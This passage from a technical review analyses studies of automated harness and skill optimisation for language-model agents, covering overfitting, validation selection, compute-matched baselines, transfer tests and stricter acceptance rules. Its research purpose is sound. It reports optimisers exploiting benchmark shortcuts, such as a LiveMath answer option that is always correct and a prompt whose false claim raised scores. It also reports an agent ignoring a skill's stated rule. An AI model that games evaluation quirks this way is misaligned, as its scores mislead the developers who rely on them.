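Microwaves heat food in kitchens generally, and this is also a rule of the simulator. Whether learning this counts as overfitting depends on the purpose of the harness. The analysis agent decides first, and a human reviews which parts were disabled and how compute was matched. A different reviewer could attribute part of the gain to the residual instead of to overfitting, or the reverse.

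Ding and colleagues treat $O$ as a lower bound, because shortcuts that the agent misses or can't separate from useful code stay in the neutralised copy. The bound holds only if disabling a shortcut removes nothing useful. If a controller uses one table both to exploit the simulator and to organise a sensible search, disabling the table could remove both benefits and make $O$ too large.

The harness for a 4B Qwen model on SWE-bench is easier to divide into parts that should transfer and parts that may not. One part warns the model when an editing command has changed no file, which would help in almost any software project. Another warns it when a patch adds at least 12 lines or deletes at least eight, because successful fixes in the feedback set tended to be short. Disabling the size warning removed 23% of the gain, but a developer whose bugs need long patches would be better off without it.

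The residual $G$ is an upper bound on general improvement, and two other SWE-bench settings show how loose it can be. The agent found no shortcuts in them and the harnesses used no extra compute, so their whole feedback gains, 8.3 and 12.5 points (four and six tasks out of 48), counted as residual. Yet both harnesses did worse than the starting one on the test set. Each had the highest feedback score in its run, so the winner's curse could account for much of the gain. The method has no term for luck, and in these two settings any luck is counted in the residual.

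### Choosing by validation score instead

In the analysis so far, Meta-Harness chose the harness with the highest feedback score. Ding and colleagues also tried the usual safeguard, a separate validation set, in all 16 Meta-Harness settings. The proposer saw each candidate's overall validation score but no results for individual tasks. For each run, the researchers tested both the candidate with the best feedback score and the one with the best validation score on the test set.

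| Benchmark | Settings | Validation tasks | Test tasks | Mean change in test score from validation selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 5 | 36 | 120 | +8.0 points |
| LiveMath | 5 | 18 | 124 | +0.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 24 | 50 | +8.5 points |
| CREATE | 2 | 80 | 561 | −0.4 units of creative utility |

Selecting by validation score raised the test score in ten settings and lowered it in six. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur about 23% of the time (one-sided sign test), so the count alone is weak evidence that validation helps. Settings on the same benchmark also use the same tasks, which weakens the evidence further. The average gains on ALFWorld and SWE-bench are large enough to matter, but each average comes from only four or five settings.

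The composition of the validation sets may explain some of the differences. ALFWorld's validation games included all six task types and the feedback games only three, so a harness that handled only those three could lose points in validation. In LiveMath, the same option was correct for every feedback question and all 18 validation questions, so the validation score could not penalise the shortcut of always choosing it. Each validation question was also worth 5.6 points.

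In 14 of the 16 settings, the validation-selected harness gained less on the test set than the feedback-selected one had gained on the feedback set. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that validation does not close the gap between the two sets. But selection inflates the best feedback score, so a gap would appear even if validation always picked the best candidate. The six losses are more direct evidence of wrong choices, because in each one the run had already produced a harness that did better on the test set than the one with the highest validation score. Some of these differences may be noise.

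### Running the old harness more often

CREATE's scoring rule rewards a large pool of valid and varied answers, so a harness can raise its score by calling the model more times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness produced a harness that makes 20 calls per question. When given the same compute, the starting harness achieved 49% of the evolved harness's gain with Haiku and beat the evolved harness with a 35B Qwen model. SkillOpt, which can edit only the skill and can't add calls, made no significant gain on CREATE.

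AHE's harness for CREATE made 2.46 calls per question on average, up from 1.04. Ding and colleagues compared it with three runs of the starting harness, which used slightly more compute than the evolved harness, so the 75% share they attribute to extra compute in that setting may be a little high.

Extra calls help on new tasks too, so a held-out test does not separate these gains from gains due to better design. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, addressed this by giving every method the same budget of five attempts per task. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works at a computer's command line, and averaged two runs with each of three models.

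Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting harness. Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but lets the agent revise its previous attempt. Harness evolution, done here with AHE, revises one harness for all the tasks, and harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task. Without unit tests (programs that check the agent's work), the model picks an answer itself or returns the last one. In the second column, which uses unit tests, a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

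| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Five attempts with successive evolved harnesses solved fewer tasks than five attempts with the starting one. Much of the apparent benefit of evolution on this benchmark could therefore come from having several tries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution, because a developer can reuse an evolved harness on new tasks without further search, but has to repeat the sampling for each new task and needs unit tests to get the results in the second column.

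Wang and colleagues tested reuse by splitting the benchmark into 45 feedback, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. The starting harness and the harness with the best validation score both averaged 63.2% on the test tasks. By model, the score changed by +1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, zero for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. With twice the search budget, the change for Opus was −0.3 points. These results are evidence against a large benefit, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a small one. Ten validation tasks are also a weak basis for choosing a harness, since each is worth 10 points.

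Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to edits that record specific fixes. Their examples include the exact version of a program to install and the answer format of one data set, but these come from harness scaling, which is designed to adapt to one task. The shared harnesses contained more general advice, such as producing a result early and copying fragile files before changing them. Even sensible, general advice can leave the score unchanged if the model already follows it or if the remaining failures have other causes.

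*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), another comparison at equal budgets, also ended in a tie. On ALFWorld, the evolved harness solved 65.7% of games and the starting harness solved 64.2%, and their results differed on only four games.

Extra attempts do not reproduce every gain, though. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a single attempt by GPT-5.5 using an evolved skill with several attempts using the starting skill, counting a task as solved if any of the several attempts succeeded. On SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, the repeated attempts came within 0.43 points of the evolved skill. On spreadsheet tasks they were 31 points behind. The evolved spreadsheet skill evidently supplied something the model rarely found by itself, either a better method or a convention that the grading requires.

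Wang and colleagues found that letting an agent rewrite its own harness helped greatly in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games with unstated rules, such an agent scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for a fixed harness under the same limit on actions. Many of the agent's useful additions were small tools, such as one that compares successive images. Harness changes can therefore do more than repeated attempts, but because each harness adapted to the game on which it was scored, the result doesn't show that it would work in another game.

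### What skill optimisers add

A single added rule can also increase the compute an agent uses on long tasks by making it take more steps. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, audited GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam. SkillAdam proposes small edits and usually tests them on ten tasks at a time. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna as agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-bench (customer service) and AutomationBench (business workflows). Every main run started from the same hand-written skill, which tells the agent to check its work before claiming to have finished.

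The optimisers produced 16 new skills. On the test tasks, with three runs of each, these averaged 0.1 points above the starting skill, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.6 points. The DeepSeek skills ranged from 11.1 points below the starting skill to 2.7 above. On the validation sets, which had at most 30 tasks, SkillOpt and GEPA had reported gains of 3 to 17 points with DeepSeek.

Zhou and colleagues then asked how large a gain each optimiser would report if its edits did nothing. They used the starting skill's recorded runs to estimate its chance of solving each validation task. They then generated random results for simulated candidates with those same chances and applied the optimiser's own selection rule. They repeated this 100,000 times for each DeepSeek run of SkillOpt or GEPA. Across runs, the simulated gain was at least as large as the reported one in 56% to 94% of repetitions.

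Much of that gain came from a starting score that was low by chance, because each of these optimiser runs measured its progress against the lowest of the starting skill's two or three recorded validation scores. When Zhou and colleagues ran a simulation that drew the starting score at random instead, identical candidates reached the gains reported on τ³-bench only 2% to 17% of the time. The reported gains are therefore poor evidence of improvement, though some of the edits may still have helped.

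With GPT-6-Luna on AutomationBench, all three optimisers improved on the starting skill, by 4.2 to 6.4 points. Only the largest gain exceeded the 5.8-point gap between the starting skill's best and worst test runs. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the hand-written skill with the sentence "Solve the task." From there, SkillOpt and GEPA raised Luna's test success from 25.0% to 43.3% and 44.4%, about the level they had reached from the hand-written skill. An optimiser can therefore find useful instructions when the starting skill has none. Similarly, in Hu and Tang's experiments, the first rewrite of a one-line prompt produced most of the improvement.

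The text of the skills helps to explain why most of them gained so little. The nine DeepSeek skills added 337 rules. Of these, 52% were instructions for the agent to check its work, which the starting skill already required, and none were instructions to read less. Of the 59 edits whose effect Zhou and colleagues could trace, 58 made the skill longer.

The agent carried out these rules as extra turns, and each turn sends the whole conversation to the model again. If the fixed prompt has $F$ tokens and each turn adds $h$ tokens to the conversation, a task that takes $R$ turns uses

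$$X = RF + \frac{R(R-1)}{2}\,h$$

input tokens. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn, going from 20 turns to 22 raises the total from 390,000 to 451,000. The agent takes 10% more turns but reads about 16% more tokens. Over all 16 skills, the measured increase in input tokens was also about 16%, and a validation score that counts only successes does not register it.

Some of the added rules suit only one benchmark. In AutomationBench, two changes made at the same moment can overwrite each other, so the optimisers added a rule that the agent make changes one at a time. With the starting skill, 56% of DeepSeek's changes shared a turn with another change, and with the learned skills at most 0.3% did. In an environment that handles simultaneous changes safely, the same rule would only add turns.

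Zhou and colleagues tested nine of the DeepSeek skills in new settings, three on GPT-6-Luna and six on another benchmark. One scored 1.9 points above the starting skill, and the other eight scored 2.5 to 9.3 points below it. The six skills tested on another benchmark had only one test run each. Most of the extra token use carried over. On AutomationBench, the skills learned on Terminal-Bench used 24% to 49% more input tokens than the starting skill.

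## Tests with changed inputs, tasks, models and harnesses

When Zhou and colleagues moved nine optimised skills to another model or benchmark, eight scored lower than the hand-written skill the optimisers started from. If those losses are real, keeping the starting skill would have been better in those eight cases. The experiment does not show whether a rejected revision would have done better than both. Few transfer studies score rejected revisions, and many compare the selected skill only with no skill.

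### Changed inputs and surroundings

An early study, *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found that automatically optimised prompts were vulnerable to changes in the mix of inputs, for example in the analysis of customer reviews. Li and colleagues proposed giving the optimiser unlabelled examples of the new inputs as well as labelled examples of the original ones. This method helps only developers who already know what the new inputs will look like.

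Few studies have directly tested the robustness of selected prompts and skills. Agrawal and colleagues searched for harmful additions to a mathematics prompt, but did not compare selected prompts with rejected ones. Ordinary paraphrases or typing errors might affect a long optimised prompt more or less than a short one.

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the order in which an agent receives its tasks. They studied two programs that let a web-browsing agent write notes after each task and use them in later ones. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank saves general lessons from both successes and failures. Neither program tries its notes on a validation set before saving them, so there are no rejected candidates to score. The results show how text an agent writes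 from its own experience can go wrong, but they do not test selection by validation score.

Ye and colleagues ran each setting three times with the same model (GPT-5-mini), harness and tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browsing tasks, the agent solved 54.8% without notes. With ReasoningBank and the default task order it solved 56.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With one shuffled order it solved 49.8%. They report an overall loss of 4.5 points under shuffled orders.

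The default order tends to start with easy tasks. In two of the three plotted task sequences, the agent's success rate without notes began at around 75% and later fell below 40%. An agent that attempts the tasks in this order writes its first notes mostly after successes. Users would not normally send their requests in order of difficulty, so the default order may have inflated earlier results.

Some of the notes recommended actions the agent could not take. The agent could only use a browser, but the model that wrote the notes lacked this information and often suggested calling a website's API. In other runs, a map site failed to load and the agent estimated a travel distance with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the formula went into the notes and the agent reused it on later tasks. The earlier the formula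 was added, the more often the agent retrieved it.

Such accidents may help explain why repeated runs differed more with notes than without. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs were 4.4 points apart without notes and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. The standard deviation between runs was higher with notes in 17 of 24 comparisons and lower in five. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the individual comparisons are rough.

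Ye and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that the note-writer lacks information about the task and the environment. D'Amour and colleagues use the term differently. When the note-writer also received the grading rules, browser error messages and a list of strategies to avoid, ReasoningBank's score in the first shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still lower than the score without notes.

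### Changed tasks

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested skill optimisers in a simulated market called EvoPathBench. The agent trades for 24 steps per episode and may revise its skill after each of five learning episodes. The model and tools stay fixed. An episode's score is

$$Y = \frac{W_T}{W_0} - 1 - 0.01N - 2\max(0, D-\bar{D}),$$

where $W_0$ and $W_T$ are the agent's wealth at the start and end, $N$ is the number of trading limits it broke, $D$ is the largest fall from its peak wealth, and $\bar{D}$ is the largest fall allowed.

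After the learning episodes, the researchers freeze the skill and test it on new episodes. Their main measure is the average $Y$ with the evolved skill minus the average $Y$ for an agent that went through the same learning episodes without updating anything. For a second measure, they run the agent again without the evolved skill in its prompt, which isolates the effect of the skill's text.

The new episodes come in two kinds. Near episodes have a different market path and different parameters. Transfer episodes also change how the agent receives its observations or which opponents it trades against. The underlying decision problem is the same in both, so the second kind is closer to a robustness evaluation than to a test on another benchmark. The table gives the average gains over the agent without updates, in the benchmark's scaled units:

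| Skill optimiser | Near episodes | Transfer episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 |

All five methods gained less on the transfer episodes, and three did worse than the agent that learned nothing. Only SkillOpt and SkillBoost test candidates on validation cases before accepting them. The other three save revisions without testing their performance, so selection by validation score cannot be the only reason gains shrink under changed conditions.

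SkillBoost, which limits how many validation cases an edit may worsen, had the best average on both kinds of episode, but one of its skills failed consistently on one transfer episode. Lin and colleagues froze the skill after its fifth update and ran it 50 times each on a near episode and that transfer episode, changing only the random seed of the execution. On the near episode, it beat the agent without updates in 43 runs, by an average of 0.82. On the transfer episode, it did worse than that agent in 48 runs, by an average of 1.86. In 45 of the 50 transfer runs, it also did worse than the same agent with the skill removed, so the skill's text caused most of the harm.

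Fifty runs of one episode are much weaker evidence about transfer than one run of each of 50 episodes. Let the effect of a skill vary between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and between repeated runs of the same episode with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With $E$ episodes and $R$ runs of each, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{ER}} .$$

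In the transfer test, $\sigma_r$ was 0.47, $E$ was 1 and $R$ was 50. The repeats reduced the second source of error to 0.07 but did not reduce the first. The skill therefore almost certainly does harm on this episode, but the result is little evidence about its effect on other episodes. SkillBoost's positive average shows that the skills it selected often helped.

Neither result shows whether SkillBoost rejected a better skill. Lin and colleagues studied that question with a generic skill updater that writes several candidates at each step. They scored every candidate, including the rejected ones, on held-out episodes not used for selection. The validation and held-out evaluations agreed only 56% to 57% of the time. When the updater accepted revisions freely, 9.3% of the accepted revisions improved held-out performance. Adding checks for improvement and for losses on individual cases raised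 that share to 29.5%, but also raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%.

With four candidates per step instead of one, the best available candidate was better by 0.50 on held-out episodes, but its lead over the saved version also grew by 0.16. The updater's average gain rose by 0.19 on near episodes but fell by 1.46 on transfer episodes, as would be expected if selection favours rules that suit familiar conditions. The drop may be partly noise, because the published comparison has no error margins and the drop is larger than any average transfer effect in the main experiment.

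One SkillBoost update shows how the highest average can belong to the wrong candidate. The relation that the agent had learned in earlier episodes had just reversed. SkillBoost then tested new skills on tasks from before and after the change. The averages imply three earlier tasks and one new one:

| Candidate | Average change on earlier tasks | Change on the new task | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
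| A | −0.68 | +3.38 | +0.34 |
| B | −2.94 | +12.14 | +0.83 |
| C | +5.29 | −8.92 | +1.74 |

Greedy acceptance would keep candidate C, which does worst under the new conditions. SkillBoost rejected all three candidates because each worsened performance on at least a quarter of the tasks. B may be the best choice if the change is permanent, although its advantage comes from a single task, and C may be better if the old conditions return. We cannot tell from the scores alone which conditions the agent will face.

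Even with a validation gate, the order of the learning episodes affected the result. Lin and colleagues gave the optimisers the same five episodes in three orders. With SkillOpt's final skill, the agent did 5.6 better than it did without updates in the original order, and 3.9 worse in the reverse order. With SkillBoost's final skill, it did 0.2 worse in the original order and 5.9 better in the reverse order. Each order offered only ten opportunities to update a skill, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Still, testing only one order would have given a misleading ranking of the two methods.

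Later learning can also damage a skill on its old tasks. In another test, the agent learned one type of task for two episodes and then updated its skill on three unrelated types. SkillOpt's score on the original type fell in 20.8% of cases, compared with 23.6% for an agent without updates. But in the worst tenth of cases, the score fell by an average of 12.7 with SkillOpt and 7.5 without updates.

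In SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues optimised a skill on OlympiadBench and applied it unchanged to Omni-MATH, another set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was higher than with no skill, by 3.7 points for GPT-5.4, 1.8 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.3 for GPT-5.4-nano. The test did not include any rejected revisions.

### Other models and harnesses

SkillOpt's remaining transfer tests keep the benchmark fixed and change either the model or the harness. The table also includes the scores of hand-written skills from Yang and colleagues' main experiment, which used the same models, harnesses and benchmarks. The harness tests all use GPT-5.5.

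| Change | Benchmark | No skill | Hand-written skill | Transferred skill | Skill optimised for the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 41.8 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-mini | LiveMath | 14.7 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.4-nano | LiveMath | 23.2 | 16.8 | 28.8 | 27.2 |
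| Codex to Claude Code | Spreadsheets | 22.1 | 37.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Claude Code to Codex | Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Codex to Claude Code | LiveMath | 40.8 | 44.0 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Claude Code to Codex | LiveMath | 35.2 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

The transferred skills raised scores over no skill by between 1.6 points (about two LiveMath questions) and 59.7 points. In two of the eight rows, the transferred skill also scored higher than one optimised for the new setting. In the other six, it scored 2 to 30 points lower.

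These tests don't change the benchmark, so anything in a skill that is specific to the benchmark still helps. Ding and colleagues found that one answer option in LiveMath is always correct, which would be just as useful to another model or in another harness. SkillOpt's rule to write computed values into spreadsheet cells would also remain useful, since the grader reads cell values in both harnesses. The large spreadsheet gains therefore show only that the skills are portable between two coding agents.

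Lin and colleagues also moved skills from Qwen3.8-Max to three smaller Qwen models. SkillOpt's skills changed the average score by +0.19 for the 4B model, −0.02 for the 9B model and +0.46 for the 27B model. SkillBoost's skills changed it by +0.27, +0.03 and +1.96, respectively. The same skills can help one model considerably and another hardly at all, and the benefit did not increase steadily with model size.

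A harness can also matter because a skill's instructions refer to what the harness displays. In *VIEWCRAFT*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) optimised skills for models that answer questions about images, forms and videos. Each skill pairs code that selects and arranges the images with written instructions for reading them. For example, the code might put early and late video frames in separate rows with timestamps, and the instructions might tell the model to match objects across the rows before counting.

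VIEWCRAFT accepts a revised skill if it scores higher than the current one on the same validation tasks, or if the scores tie and the images supply more of the evidence needed to answer the question. Over eight benchmarks and three runs, the selected skills averaged 69.2 on held-out tasks, compared with 63.1 for a bare call to the model. Xu and colleagues report that the skills also beat a bare call in every transfer to another model. As in SkillOpt's tests, the comparison does not include rejected skills.

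A further experiment tested the two parts of the selected skills separately. The average score was 64.5 with the learned instructions and the original arrangement of images, and 64.0 with the learned arrangement and the original instructions. Most of the 6.1-point gain over a bare call therefore depended on using both parts together. A developer who copied only the instructions into a harness that displayed images differently could lose much of the benefit.

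Because of the same dependence, an optimiser can lose a useful change when it rejects a revision. If a revision changes both the arrangement and the instructions and lowers the score, VIEWCRAFT may test the new arrangement again with the old instructions. In the main experiments, 21 such retries ended up in the saved skills.

### When agents do not open the skill

*MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a harness affects the use of a skill. In both harnesses tested, Claude Code and Codex, the agent always sees a short description of the skill but has to open the file to read the rest. The researchers gave nine models the same 154 medical tasks and skills in each harness. Under natural use, the agent decided whether to open the skill. Under supported use, the prompt told it to read the skill and apply the relevant steps.

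| Average over nine models | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the skill, natural use | 12.5% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy, natural use | 26.5% | 50.3% |
| Agent opened the skill, supported use | 96.9% | 99.6% |

Under natural use, the two harnesses differed most with DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 38.96 points, or 60 of the 154 tasks. Their average accuracies were within 1 point of each other with no skill and within 2 points under supported use, so the gap under natural use came mainly from whether and how the agents used the skill. In terms of Xia and colleagues' split, the harness changed the share of tasks on which the skill acts.

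Opening the skill file was not always enough. On tasks where agents opened it under both conditions, supported use still raised accuracy from 69% to 85% in Claude Code and from 64% to 84% in Codex. In one run, a model read the skill's rule for a blood chemistry calculation, called it "unambiguous", and then used a different formula from memory.

The 38.96-point difference comes from the original skills, before any revision, so it is not a transfer loss of an optimised skill. Hua and colleagues also built the benchmark from tasks that a screening model failed under natural use and solved under supported use, and they kept one run per task and condition. On a less selective set of tasks, the harness might make a much smaller difference.

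To improve the skills, the researchers ran the same training tasks under natural and supported use. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the records from both, identified rules that the agent had missed or misapplied, and rewrote the skill. Each rewrite produced three candidates, with a new description, a new main text or both. The changes were reviewed for support in the original materials, and the program then chose among the candidates and the original skill by their validation scores under natural use.

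The four skills had 62 training tasks, 60 validation tasks and 87 test tasks between them. Three models, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Atria-Dawn-Preview, each served as the source for a set of revised skills in Claude Code. The researchers then froze the skills and tested them with other models, and with the same model in Codex. All gains are relative to the original skills in the same setting:

| Test setting | Number of tests | Gain in accuracy |
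|---|---|---|
| Source model, Claude Code | 3 | 33.3 to 55.2 points |
| Another model | 9 | 16.1 to 50.6 points |
| Source model, Codex | 3 | 23.0 to 40.2 points |

The description seems to explain much of this success. In a separate experiment with GLM-5.2, changing only the descriptions led the agent to open the skill on all 87 test tasks, up from 54, and to solve 84 of them, up from 46. An instruction that makes an agent read the relevant file can help in any harness where agents tend to skip that file.

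Hua and colleagues also compared the selected skills with the other candidates, though only for GLM-5.2 in the original setting. The program had selected the skills with both parts revised, and these solved 96.6% of the test tasks. The versions with only a new description solved 88.5%, and those with only a new main text solved 52.9%. The program's selection was therefore good for new tasks of the same kind, but the transfer tests did not include the partial revisions, so one of them might have been better for another model.

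Some results also got worse despite the average gains. With Atria-Dawn-Preview, the revised skills raised the number of solved tasks from 42 to 77 but lowered it on one task type, clinical evidence screening, from 10 to 8 out of 13. In that group, the agent solved one task it had previously failed and failed three it had previously solved. All three required the agent to exclude studies that had assigned patients to treatments alternately instead of at random. With the original skill, the agent consulted the reference file on study design and excluded these studies. With the revised skill, it called no tools and included them.

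Hua and colleagues later repeated the optimisation three times with the released version of the model. Overall accuracy rose by 28.7, 21.8 and 34.5 points, and the loss on clinical screening did not recur. However, in the second run, the score on tasks about genetic variants fell from 27 out of 27 to 22, a drop that a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss.

### Why the findings differ

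The studies with positive results mostly used weaker comparisons than the one with the most negative result:

| Source | What changed | Comparison | Transferred skill did better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Model, harness or mathematics benchmark | No skill | 11 of 11 tests |
| Xu and colleagues | Model | A bare call | Every test |
| Hua and colleagues | Model or harness | Original skill, which agents often left unopened | 12 of 12 tests |
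| Lin and colleagues | Model | The same model without the skill | 5 of 6 tests |
| Lin and colleagues | Observations or opponents | An agent without updates | 2 of 5 methods |
| Zhou and colleagues | Model or benchmark | A competent hand-written skill | 1 of 9 tests |

SkillOpt's results depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. In the eight model and harness tests, the transferred skill always beat no skill, but it beat the hand-written skill in only four. On spreadsheet tasks with GPT-5.4-nano, it scored 3 points above no skill and 15 points below the hand-written one. An agent with good instructions already succeeds on more tasks, so a new skill has fewer failures to fix and more chances to cause new ones.

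Changes to a skill's setting are harder to rank by size, and size seems to matter less than whether the change affects something the skill's rules rely on. SkillOpt's spreadsheet skills gained over 40 points in another harness, where the spreadsheet files and the grader stayed the same. Its trading skills lost their advantage when the market observations or opponents changed, even though a new way of presenting observations sounds like a smaller change than a new harness. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment isolated individual rules to test it.

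MedSkill-E² may also test transfer less broadly than its use of new models and harnesses suggests. Its 87 test tasks came from 20 sources, and all 54 tasks about genetic variants and gene enrichment were variations on two problems. Hua and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole sources. The 95% interval for the 40-point gain with Atria-Dawn-Preview in the original harness then ran from 15 to 65 points, and the interval for one of the three later runs ran from −10 to 55.

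The tests also differ in how often they were repeated. SkillOpt reports one score per transfer setting, without error margins, and its eleven tests reuse seven skills. The results are consistently positive, so it is unlikely that all the gains are luck, but the smaller ones could be. Zhou and colleagues also ran most of their transfer tests only once. In the three later MedSkill-E² tests, the original skills solved 56, 59 and 48 of the same 87 tasks. The result of a single test could therefore have differed by as much as 11 tasks, or almost 13 percentage points, without any change to the skills.

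## Trials of stricter acceptance rules

A rule stricter than greedy acceptance lets through fewer lucky candidates, but it also rejects some real improvements. Researchers have tried six rules, listed here roughly from loose to strict:

| Rule | When the candidate replaces the incumbent |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | Always |
| Greedy | It scores higher on the validation set |
| Bayes threshold | Its expected true gain is positive, given its score and the record of earlier edits |
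| Choose, then confirm | It has the best score on one half of the validation set and also beats the incumbent on the other half |
| Paired test | Its wins outnumber its broken tasks by more than chance would readily explain |
| Sequential test | As for the paired test, but the program checks the evidence after each task and can stop early |

### Is any check better than none?

In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the two loosest rules. Their agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, controlled a simulated robot arm by looking at screenshots of a 3D scene and positioning a virtual gripper. In each round, a second agent running the same model read the records of up to 100 attempts and made one change to the harness.

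When the loop accepted every change, success on the 100 training cases rose from 42% to 47% by round 5, fell to 34% by round 8, and was 38% in round 10, when the researchers stopped the run. With 20 training cases, success fell from 40% to 15% within 20 rounds.

Greedy acceptance, which Wei and colleagues call champion-challenger selection, raised success on the 100 training cases from 41% to 60% over 30 rounds. On 100 attempts at held-out tasks, the final harness succeeded 67% of the time and the starting harness 51%. Wei and colleagues did not run the accept-everything harness on the held-out tasks, so the two rules can be compared only on training scores. That comparison favours greedy acceptance, because the rule discards any candidate that would lower the recorded training score.

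The held-out results give weaker support for the decisions to accept or reject harnesses. Wei and colleagues tested 20 evolved harnesses from runs with 5, 10, 20 or 100 training cases. The accepted ones averaged 54.0% and the rejected ones 50.9%. The final harnesses from the three smaller runs scored 47%, 54% and 51%, about the same as the starting harness. With more training cases, comparisons are more reliable, but the second agent also sees more failures, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

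In a shorter trial on kitchen tasks, two accepted changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's successes from 2 to 37 out of 100. The same harness raised successes from 37 to 83 for GPT-6 Astra, which was not used in the search. This test reused the cases from the search and did not include the two changes that the loop had rejected.

Checking new prompts before accepting them made less difference in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised one-line prompts for science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying. One version of the loop immediately replaced the old prompt with each new one. The other wrote three candidates, scored them on 50 validation questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current prompt.

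The check produced no statistically significant improvement across eight ways of writing revisions and three benchmarks. However, Melcer and colleagues ran each checked version only five times, and a single comparison had only an 18% chance of detecting even a large benefit.

The check did help on the logic puzzles when a second model graded the answers from 0 to 100 and its comments guided the revisions. Melcer and colleagues then tested whether the check helped by blocking harmful revisions or because the extra candidates gave the program more chances to find a good prompt. They ran 40 loops without the check and 15 with it for each number of candidates per step, from one to five. With one candidate, the check can only block revisions, and it made no significant difference (p = 0.44). With five, the loops did significantly better than without the check (p = 0.0014). Most of the benefit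 in this setting therefore seems to have come from the extra candidates.

One of the best prompts from a checked run included the false statement that the puzzles always have a definite answer. The correct answer for some characters is "unknown", but the model gave that answer too often, so the false statement raised the score. A stricter test on puzzles from the same source would also have favoured this prompt.

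The two studies' results may differ because revisions did harm more often in one than in the other. In the robot run with 100 cases, 22 of 30 candidates failed to beat the incumbent. A one-line prompt is easier to improve, so accepting every revision is less risky at first. Neither study tested this explanation.

### SAGE: an exact test on wins and broken tasks

SkillOpt's gate compares two average scores. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, kept SkillOpt's method of writing edits but replaced its gate with one that compares the skills task by task. Let $w$ be the number of wins, which are validation tasks that the candidate solves and the incumbent fails, and let $\ell$ be the number of broken tasks. Greedy acceptance requires only that $w > \ell$. SAGE requires three conditions:

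1. The gain must be positive after a penalty for broken tasks, so $w - \lambda\ell > 0$. The penalty $\lambda$ is at least 1. If it is 2, each broken task cancels two wins.
2. The wins must be too numerous to be a likely result of chance, so a p-value must be below a chosen level $\alpha$.
3. The candidate must not break more than a share $\tau$ of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

The p-value uses only tasks on which the two skills disagree. Let $q$ be the true share of these disagreements that are wins. The penalised gain is zero when $q = \lambda(1-q)$, which gives $q = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The test asks how often a candidate exactly at this break-even point would have at least $w$ wins:

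$$p_\lambda = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(w+\ell,\ \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right) \geq w\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(m, q)$ is the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The inequality must include $w$ itself, so that when the two skills never disagree, the p-value is 1 and the gate keeps the incumbent.

With $\lambda = 1$, the coin is fair and the test is the one-sided exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. Suppose a candidate has five wins and breaks three tasks. The chance of five or more heads in eight fair tosses is

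$$\frac{56+28+8+1}{256} \approx 0.36,$$

so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. Eight wins with no broken tasks have a p-value of $1/256$, or about 0.004. Greedy acceptance would keep both candidates, while a test at the 5% level would keep only the second.

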